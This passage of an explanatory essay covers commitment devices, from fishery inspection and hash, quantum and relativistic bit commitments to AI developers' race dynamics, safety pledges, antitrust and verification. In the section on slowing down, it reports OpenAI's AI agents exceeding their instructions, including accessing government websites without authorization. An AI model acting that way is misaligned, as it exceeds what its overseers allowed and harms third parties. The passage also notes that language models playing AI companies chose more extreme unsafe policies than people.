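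The term fits in one respect, since the firms no longer act independently. But a harbor inspector who weighs each catch and fines firms that exceed their limit also ties each firm's earnings to its agreement with the other. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Mamada and Perrings draw on, attributed the success of some shared fisheries and pastures to their rules, monitoring and penalties. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* also emphasizes that many kinds of community, private and state institutions can work, and it uses no quantum terms.

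The EWL payoffs can be translated into such a rule. Suppose an inspector confiscates an overfishing firm's gains with probability p and gives them to the firm that kept to its limit. With the usual payoffs, overfishing against a firm that keeps to its limit then earns 5(1 − p) on average, which is no better than the 3 from mutual restraint once p reaches 2/5. The two-parameter game has the same threshold for sin²γ. A community can estimate p from its records and raise it by hiring more inspectors, whereas fishing firms have no entanglement to measure.

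## Cryptographic and quantum forms of commitment

The deposit holder, mediator and harbor inspector in the previous section all have to be honest. Cryptographers try to provide similar services using mathematics or physics, so that nobody has to trust a particular person. One of their basic tools is called a commitment, but it does a different job from a commitment device in game theory.

### Committing to a word

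A *bit commitment* lets Alice fix a value now and reveal it to Bob later. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) compares it to putting the value in a closed safe in front of everybody. The commitment must be *hiding*, so that Bob learns nothing about the value until Alice opens the commitment, and *binding*, so that Alice cannot change the value after committing to it.

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that give the same string. Alice writes "cooperate", adds a long random number, and sends Bob the hash of the two together. To open the commitment, she sends him the word and the number, and he checks that they give the same hash. To change her word, Alice would need a second text with the same hash.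 Without the random number, Bob could hash both "cooperate" and "defect" and see which one matched.

The idea goes back to Manuel Blum, who, according to *String commitment from unstructured noise* (2025), used it to toss a coin between people who don't trust each other. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces his own, and Alice opens hers. The coin is heads if the bits match. Neither can choose a bit in response to the other's, but Alice can refuse to open hers if she dislikes the result.

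Suppose Alice commits to the word "cooperate" before she plays the prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. When she opens the commitment, Bob can confirm that she chose the word earlier and hasn't changed it. The hash binds her to the word but doesn't affect her move, so defecting still gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does.

A referee could treat the committed values as the moves, wait until both players have opened their commitments, and then pay them according to the payoff table. Alice could no longer change her move, but she would commit to "defect" for the same reason as before. The hiding property also rules out the conditional promise she needs, since Bob cannot respond to a value he can't see. The commitments would only ensure that neither player saw the other's move before choosing, which the original game already assumes.

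### Why quantum mechanics cannot guarantee a commitment

The security of a hash depends on the unproven assumption that certain calculations are too hard to carry out. Physicists hoped quantum mechanics could provide *unconditional* security, which would hold even against a cheater with unlimited computing power.

In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard described a way to commit to a bit using polarized photons. To commit to 0, Alice sends Bob photons that she has polarized at random either horizontally or vertically. To commit to 1, she uses the two diagonal directions instead. Bob randomly chooses whether to measure each photon as horizontal or vertical, or along the diagonals. His results are random for either commitment, so he learns nothing about the bit. To open the commitment, Alice announces the bit and the polarization of every photon, and Bob checks the photons that he measured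 in the matching way. If she sent horizontal and vertical photons but claims they were diagonal, she has to guess Bob's random result for each photon he measured diagonally. With 50 such photons, her chance of success is about one in 10¹⁵.

Alice can cheat by sending halves of entangled pairs, as Bennett and Brassard noted in the same paper. In Mayers's *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible* (1997), each pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. This equals (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2 in terms of the diagonal states |+⟩ and |−⟩, so measuring both halves the same way gives matching results for either kind of measurement. Alice keeps her halves unmeasured until she has to open the commitment. Then she picks the bit she prefers, measures in the corresponding way, and can tell Bob every result correctly.

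Later protocols were supposed to block this attack, and researchers generally accepted one from 1993 as secure. Mayers showed that it was not, and so did Lo and Chau (1997), in *Is Quantum Bit Commitment Really Possible?*. The argument covers every protocol in which the players simply exchange classical or quantum messages:

1. Alice carries out her part without measuring anything, so that any random choices remain in superposition. At the end of the commit phase, the joint state of her qubits and Bob's is |ψ₀⟩ if she chose 0 and |ψ₁⟩ if she chose 1.
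2. If the protocol hides the bit perfectly, every measurement that Bob could make on his qubits has the same odds in both cases.
3. Whenever that is true, one can write the two states as |ψ₀⟩ = Σ √λₖ |eₖ⟩|φₖ⟩ and |ψ₁⟩ = Σ √λₖ |e′ₖ⟩|φₖ⟩. The numbers λₖ and Bob's states φₖ are the same in both, and only Alice's states differ.
4. A rotation that takes each eₖ to e′ₖ therefore turns |ψ₀⟩ into |ψ₁⟩, and it acts only on Alice's qubits. She can always commit to 0 and apply the rotation later if she would rather open 1.

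Benjamin and Hayden used a similar fact to show that no definite move is safe in the full EWL game, where Bob can undo Alice's move by acting on his own qubit. Here, Alice can undo her own commitment without touching Bob's qubits.

Even if Bob can learn a little about the bit, Alice can still cheat with a probability of success close to 1. In *Why quantum bit commitment and ideal quantum coin tossing are impossible*, Lo and Chau compare the situation to two novels with identical first halves, where handing over the first half does not commit someone to either ending.

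Mayers exempts from the proof protocols that use a device both players trust, which brings back the trusted party. The cheater generally needs a quantum computer and has to store qubits until the opening. *Reexamination of Quantum Bit Commitment* therefore credits the proposed protocols with good practical security as long as the attack remains hard to perform. Other researchers prove security by assuming that the cheater's quantum memory is small or noisy.

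### Commitments enforced by the speed of light

Mayers believed that the proof also covered protocols based on special relativity, but Kent (1999), in *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment*, described one to which it does not apply. The rotation in step 4 acts on everything Alice holds. If she has to divide her information between two distant agents, they cannot perform the rotation together in time.

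Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, used a protocol of this type in Geneva. Alice and Bob each placed one agent at each end of a 7-kilometer line. Alice's agents had drawn up a shared list of secret random strings a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on beforehand.

At the first site, Bob's agent sends a random string x₁. Alice's agent replies with a₁ to commit to 0, or with a₁ combined bit by bit with x₁ to commit to 1. Both replies look random to Bob, who does not know a₁. To open the commitment, Alice's other agent reveals the bit and a₁ at the second site. To lie about the bit, this agent would need x₁, which only Alice's first agent has seen, and light takes 23.3 microseconds to travel between the sites. Bob's agent accepts only answers that arrive sooner than that.

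Such a commitment would expire almost immediately. *Experimental bit commitment based on quantum communication and special relativity* (2013) reports one between Geneva and Singapore that lasted 15.6 milliseconds, using a different protocol with photons. To make a commitment last longer, Alice's second agent uses a new string from Bob and the secret a₂ to commit to a₁ instead of revealing it. The first agent then commits to a₂, and the two keep taking turns.

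Verbanis and colleagues sustained a commitment for 24 hours, with a round about every 17 microseconds. This took 5 billion rounds and 162 gigabytes of data, and the chance of successful cheating was at most 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The equipment was ordinary for quantum cryptography and included computers with programmable chips, satellite-synchronized clocks and short optical links. They estimate that a commitment could last a year with the same layout, or with agents 10,000 kilometers apart, in which case it would need only 81 gigabytes.

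The bounds behind these figures cover only cheaters who use classical methods. Kent announced the original protocol as secure against quantum attacks too, but *Unconditionally Secure Commitment of a Certified Classical Bit is Impossible* describes that claim as a conjecture. Physicists still use the technique, for example in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025). The commitment is still to a value, and Alice can abandon it at any time by telling her agents to stop answering.

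### Keys that sign only once

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. An ordinary key can sign any number of messages, so Alice could sign "I will cooperate" for Bob and "I will defect" for someone else. Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020), in *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, proposed a *one-shot signature*, whose key can sign only one message. The key has to be a quantum state, which in general cannot be copied, because the owner of a classical key could copy it before signing.

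In these schemes, the public key labels a hidden set of bit strings, half of which begin with 0 and half with 1. The secret key is an equal superposition of all the strings in the set. A signature on the bit 0 is any string from the set that begins with 0, and likewise for 1. To sign 0, Alice measures the first qubit. If she reads 1, she applies an operation that moves the superposition to the other half of the set. She then measures the remaining qubits to get a single string. If she generates another key, she gets a different public key, so she can't produce a second signature for the old key.

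The proof in the 2020 paper contained a serious error, and its authors retracted it. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, gave the first construction with a proof based on widely studied assumptions. It needs strong versions of three:

- Indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs produced the result.
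- One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- The hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

The same work shows that an ordinary hash commitment may fail against a quantum cheater. Shmueli and Zhandry construct a hash function for which nobody can find two texts with the same hash, yet a quantum player can publish a hash and choose between texts later. If Alice used it to commit to a bit, she could later open the commitment as either 0 or 1, but not both. Cryptographers therefore require a stronger kind of binding against quantum attackers, which they already know how to achieve under most of the usual assumptions.

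A one-shot signature lets Alice sign only one statement under a given key. This changes little in the prisoner's dilemma, since she can sign "defect", or sign "cooperate" and then defect. The signature commits her to an action only when signing is itself the action. In the payment system that Shmueli and Zhandry describe, Bob generates a new key and Alice transfers the money to him by signing its public part with her own key. She cannot then spend the money again by signing a key of Carol's. A player could similarly sign one instruction to an agent and prove that no later instruction under that key can replace it, but the agent would have to ignore orders that arrive in any other form.

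The hardware for this does not yet exist. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, worked out complete circuits for a simplified scheme. At a security setting of 2, it needs 206 logical qubits, meaning qubits protected against errors. At a setting of 10, still far below what a real system would use, it needs 2,438 logical qubits and about 680 million operations to generate one key. The key alone takes up 210 qubits at that setting, and would take up 3,240 at a setting of 40 if the pattern in the published sizes holds.

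These figures leave out obfuscation, without which the scheme is not secure. Muraleedharan and colleagues consider the versions with security proofs against quantum attack largely impractical. The scheme also needs a trusted party to run the initial setup.

The owner must then keep the key's quantum state intact until she signs, which could take months for a promise about the future. Huang, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, substantially reduced the key's size, in some cases making it grow as slowly as possible. They expect long-lasting quantum memory to remain one of the scarcest resources in quantum computing.

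### Proof of deletion

A person who has received a file can promise to delete it, but cannot prove that no copy remains. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) shows how a recipient can prove deletion of an encrypted message in quantum form.

Alice encodes random bits in qubits, some in the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ and others in the diagonal states. She disguises her message with the bits encoded as |0⟩ and |1⟩, and keeps the positions secret as part of the key. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and sends Alice the results. This destroys the information that disguises the message, and Alice checks his results against the diagonal bits she encoded. If Bob instead measures in the |0⟩/|1⟩ basis to keep the message, his results for the diagonal qubits are random, and the chance that 100 of them all match Alice's bits is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

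The guarantee does not depend on any calculation being hard. The players only have to prepare and measure single qubits, and Broadbent and Islam considered the scheme feasible with the technology of the time. But Bob needs quantum memory to delay choosing between deleting the message and reading it.

Broadbent and Islam suggest using the scheme for a loan. Bob lends Alice money, and she gives him an encrypted check for the loan plus 15% interest. Her computer will send him the key on the due date. If Bob wants his money back early, he first sends her proof that he has deleted the check. Deletion does act as a commitment device here, because Bob can no longer cash the check.

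The proof works only if Bob deletes the encrypted message before he gets the key. If he has both, he can read the message and still produce a valid certificate, so the scheme gives no guarantee about data he has already used. In the original version, only a holder of the secret key can check the certificate. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes a version that anyone can check and that uses only classical messages, but it requires one-shot signatures and so has the same hardware problem as they do.

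### Replacing the person who sends the signals

In the version of Chicken described earlier, a trusted device picked (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C) with equal probability and told each player only their own move. In 2000 the cryptographers Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed that two players can do without such a device if neither can break the encryption they use. Applied to this example, their method works as follows:

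1. Alice shuffles the three pairs of moves, encrypts every entry and sends the list to Bob.
2. Bob picks one pair without being able to read it. He disguises the encryption of Alice's move so that she can't recognize it, adds a secret random number to the encryption of his own, and returns both.
3. Alice decrypts them. She learns her own move and a disguised version of his, which she sends back.
4. Bob removes his random number and learns his move.

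Alice doesn't know which pair Bob picked, and he doesn't know how she shuffled the list. Without further checks, she could fill the list with three copies of (D, C) and always get to defect. Each player therefore has to prove that they followed the rules, using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals nothing else.

Alice also learns her recommended move first and might quit if she dislikes it. Bob can deter this by defecting whenever she quits, since she then gets at most 2, while obeying a recommendation to cooperate earns her 4 on average. He would have no reason to switch to cooperating, because he gets 8 if he defects and she cooperates.

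The method belongs to a field called *secure computation*, in which people compute a joint result without revealing their own data. Lo and Chau give the example of two firms that want to know whether together they have more than a million dollars for a joint venture. Classical methods need either a trusted intermediary or an assumption that some calculation is hard. Researchers had hoped to avoid both requirements by building on quantum bit commitment, but the impossibility proof ruled this out.

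Replacing the signaller does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because players ignore any recommendation to cooperate. Secure computation could also compute the moves a mediator would play for Alice and Bob, but each of them could still choose a different move.

### Contracts that hold deposits

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and release it according to rules that neither player can alter afterwards. It could therefore replace the person who held the deposits in the previous section, and nobody could steal the money or refuse to return it. Alice and Bob could each deposit 3, and if only one of them paid by a deadline, the program would return that deposit.

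The program still needs information about who defected. If defecting means moving money on the same blockchain, the program can detect or block the move itself. But it has no access to what happens in a fishery or a factory, so somebody has to report it. Programmers call this outside source an *oracle*, and it has the power that the deposit holder used to have. With a deposit of 3, a player who defects against a cooperator ends up with 2 if the oracle's report is true and 5 if it is false, so she would pay up to 3 for a false report.

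Honest mistakes matter too. Suppose the oracle reports a real defection with probability q and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability f, and the program destroys the deposit d of anyone it reports. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − qd on average and cooperating earns 3 − fd, so cooperating pays only if

(q − f)d > 2.

An oracle that catches 60% of defections and wrongly accuses 10% of cooperators requires a deposit of more than 4. Players who keep the agreement then lose at least 0.4 each on average, because some are wrongly accused. A larger deposit can make up for a less accurate oracle, but it also increases the amount honest players lose.

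Several independent oracles would be harder to bribe, and each could put up a deposit, but someone would then have to decide which oracle had lied. One-shot signatures could make some smart contracts possible without a blockchain, but they do not solve this problem either, because a quantum key gives no information about what happened in the fishery.

### Weaknesses found by AI

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish their techniques. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. These standards are designed to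 withstand quantum computers.

Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 and support the US government's call for others to speed up. This suggests the problem lies in older methods, such as those based on factoring or elliptic curves, but neither company has confirmed this.

The publicly named targets come from an earlier announcement in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The model also sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK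 and Reduced-Round AES* (2026) explains that this attack applies to a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the full version with the same key length has ten. Neither result affects systems in use.

The companies did not name hash functions, obfuscation or LWE in these announcements, though hash commitments and one-shot signatures rely on them. Several of the NIST standards they describe as unaffected are based on versions of LWE. Relativistic commitments and Broadbent and Islam's original deletion scheme don't depend on any calculation being hard, so no discovery of this kind could weaken them.

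Smart contracts may be more exposed, because most blockchains use elliptic-curve signatures. If someone learned to forge these, they could send a false report in the oracle's name and make the program confiscate an honest player's deposit.

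## The incentives and promises of AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, but they compete to build the most capable AI models. A developer that spends extra months on safety may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. In the payoff table, slowing down is cooperating and racing is defecting. The competition is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer would race whatever its rival did, even though both would rather slow down together than race together.

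The developers' public remarks don't settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). People in a prisoner's dilemma would feel that pressure, but so would people who would gladly slow down if they could count on their rivals to do the same. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how a developer would act if it were sure that the others had slowed.

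### Earlier models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of the race between AI developers in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a developer's score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins, and the winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between developers, or how much each minds losing.

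Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e measures the enmity between them. The follower therefore does better by cutting safety to win whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader keeps s no higher than that. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 90%. With e at 0.2, it falls to 50%.

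A disaster hurts all developers in this model equally, yet they still cut safety. At full enmity, losing the race is as bad for a developer as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by taking risks.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that favor cooperation. Four concern the payoffs: a large benefit from mutual cooperation (R), a small loss from cooperating alone (S), a small gain from exploiting a cooperator (T), and a bad result when nobody cooperates (P). The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate. The paper argues that some developers may misjudge these payoffs, for example by caring too much about relative gains, and that correcting these misjudgments would help.

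Trust between developers helps only if the payoffs already make each prefer to slow down when its rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that was sure its rival would slow down would still race.

### When everyone fears the same disaster

Take the usual payoffs and add a disaster that costs both developers 30, whoever causes it. Suppose one racing developer creates a 10% chance of disaster, and a second racer adds nothing to it. Each developer then loses 3 on average in every cell except mutual slowing:

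| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows down** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Developer races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Racing no longer dominates, because the best reply to a rival that slows down is to slow down too. The game is now a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both equilibria. A developer does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so assurance that the rival will slow down may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance is not enough, and something such as a fine or a deposit has to change the payoffs. If the loss from the disaster were less than 20, this game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

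Racing remains an equilibrium even if the disaster is made worse. If the rival races, the developer faces the same 10% chance of disaster whether or not it races too, so the expected loss from disaster is the same for both choices and racing is better by 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is.

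That conclusion depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If two racers create a 20% chance of disaster instead of 10%, each developer gets −5 when both race, while one that slows down alone still gets −3. Slowing down is then each developer's best choice whatever the rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The division is plausible because a developer that adopts a security practice alone can drop it later with little loss, while time lost in a race is hard to make up.

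### Races that last many rounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game in detail. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and the race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average.

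The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round is a game called Deadlock and has no dilemma. But every unsafe choice adds to the risk that a company loses everything it has earned, including the prize. If p is that risk for a company that is always unsafe, two such companies earn an average of 68(1 − p) each, and two that are always safe earn an average of 59 each.

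These totals imply a prize of 100, shared equally in a tie. If a company that is ahead takes all of it, a company that is always unsafe averages 121.6(1 − p) against one that is always safe, which averages 5.4. The level of risk then determines which game the two are playing:

| Risk p | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
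| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Here the risk falls only on the company that takes it, like a deposit that a defector may lose. In the experiment, falling behind in the race drove players toward unsafe development. Language models playing the companies adopted more extreme policies than people did.

Repetition also allows retaliation. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50% and the other player notices a defection after one round. If noticing takes three rounds, the chance has to be at least 79%, and if it takes six, 89%. Retaliation also fails if the defector gains a lead that nobody can close, which is a real possibility if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

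### More developers, and governments

Cooperation in a stag hunt becomes harder with more players. Suppose there are five developers, the payoffs are those of the stag hunt table, and a single racer is enough to create the danger. Each developer needs to be more than 50% sure that all four of the others will slow down. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 84% sure of each one.

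Governments can change the payoffs for companies under their laws, but governments also compete with each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each tries to maximize its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. An economy that slows down alone always lowers this difference for itself, so both race.

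Mutual racing lowers both scores, and so creates a dilemma, only if ψ is above 1. If racing adds the same capability m to both economies, each one's score changes by (1 − ψ)m, which is a gain when ψ is below 1. Neither economy would then regret the race by its own measure, and any harm would have to come from risks that the formula leaves out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases the risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that can race or pause, and argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

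These models differ mainly in their assumptions about payoffs that nobody has measured, such as the chance of disaster and the value of winning. That makes the developers' own conduct important evidence.

### Promises that developers withdrew or kept conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge did not depend on rivals doing the same. By October 2024 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk, because its own contribution would then be small. The stag hunt table also assumes that a second racer adds little risk.

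On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a roadmap, risk reports and external review. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

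In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. Game theory offers a partial defense, since a player bound to cooperate unconditionally gets the worst payoff against a defector. But the pledge was always a weak commitment device, because Anthropic could change it alone and the only penalty was to its reputation. It has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May.

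OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change. This clause resembles the threat to defect in a program equilibrium, but it has no matching promise to do more if rivals do more.

A different promise may come closer to what the theory requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day version on its own.

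### Slowing down alone

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

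In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if we were six model generations away from losing control, the waits would total only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. If each company in the race adds to the danger, stopping is also in the interest of a company that gives the disaster enough weight.

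Anthropic has also been speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in a review that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

OpenAI has paused training work twice without waiting for other developers. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

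From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). During the pause, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet its safety standard.

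OpenAI would not have paused if racing were always the better choice. But both pauses were short, and the September one followed incidents that threatened OpenAI's own reputation and legal position. The pauses fit the race game in which a company bears the risk of its own unsafe choices. They are little evidence of whether OpenAI would delay its work for months to reduce a danger it shares with everyone.

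The next table sorts these promises and actions. Outside reviewers may see more than rivals do.

| Promise or action | Type | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Withdrawn in February 2026 | The published text and its revisions |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Unconditional, but an experiment | When a model is released, but not when Anthropic's researchers begin to use it |
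| Anthropic's delay of pretraining to January | Depends on its own security work | The announcement, but not whether training has begun |
| OpenAI's September pause | Depended on its own safeguards | The announcement and a delayed release, but not what its chips were doing |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed for a law covering all frontier developers | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | Depends on rivals | OpenAI's announcement of a change |

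### What the law allows competitors to agree

In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to help AI companies discuss safety with one another, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators.

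On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They treat Altman's decision not to wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

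They also accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. A company may safely announce "I will slow down", but that does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. "I will slow down if you do" could help, though a court may read it as an offer to a competitor.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Agreements to share information about dangerous behavior in AI models are probably easier to defend than agreements on the pace of development, because sharing information doesn't limit what anyone may sell.

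The uncertainty could discourage even useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing, and explores how US policy could make room for both. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the US antitrust agencies in May for "safe harbors", conditions under which companies would know cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity was allowed.

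In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published antitrust experts' views on whether such cooperation needs special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the regulators. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin, and its only comparable guidance on standards set by competitors covers sustainability.

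### Whether developers should coordinate

The argument for coordination is strongest if developers are in a stag hunt. Each would then prefer to slow down if the others did, and talks could give them the confidence to do so with little effort. Amodei thinks some incentives already point that way. Candidates often choose an employer for its safety practices, and other companies adopt those practices once they lose recruits. This lowers the gain from racing, though it probably does more to spread visible practices than to make companies accept months of delay.

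But competitors who coordinate better may do so at other people's expense, like the two airlines with entangled signals. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say subscribers would get worse products for their money. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A joint slowdown could protect the leader's position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they propose a structure for safety talks.

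These are good objections to a private pact, but they don't apply equally to a public rule. A legal speed limit would need no agreement between competitors, and penalties could change the payoffs even in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could still lobby for a rule that suits them, and Amodei's proposal would let an agency decide whether to lengthen the waiting period.

A US law would also leave out developers in China. Amodei proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. China's government would then have to trust a joint slowdown with a rival that is openly trying to stay ahead.

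## Checking whether AI developers keep an agreement

Rival developers have little reason to trust each other's promises, and rival governments have even less. An agreement between them would need *verification*, a way for each party to check whether the other is keeping it. It would also need a penalty large enough that cheating is not worth the risk.

### Detection and penalties

In the deposit example, whoever held the money saw every defection. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a breach with probability q. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and expects to lose q times the penalty d, so the penalty deters only if

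qd > 2.

| Chance of catching a breach | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 5% | 40 |

Large penalties can't always make up for poor detection, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If cheating were worth 100 to a developer that could pay at most 150, inspectors would have to catch more than two thirds of breaches to deter it.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If six independent checks each catch a breach 20% of the time, the chance that all six miss it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The penalty then has to exceed only 2.7 instead of 10. Six monthly inspections of a breach that lasts half a year would work equally well if they were also independent, but they may not be, because whatever fools one inspector may also fool the next.

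### What an agreement could limit

| Limit on | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Buildings, power use, chip sales | Chips that nobody declared |
| Training runs | Long periods of high power use | What the chips are computing |
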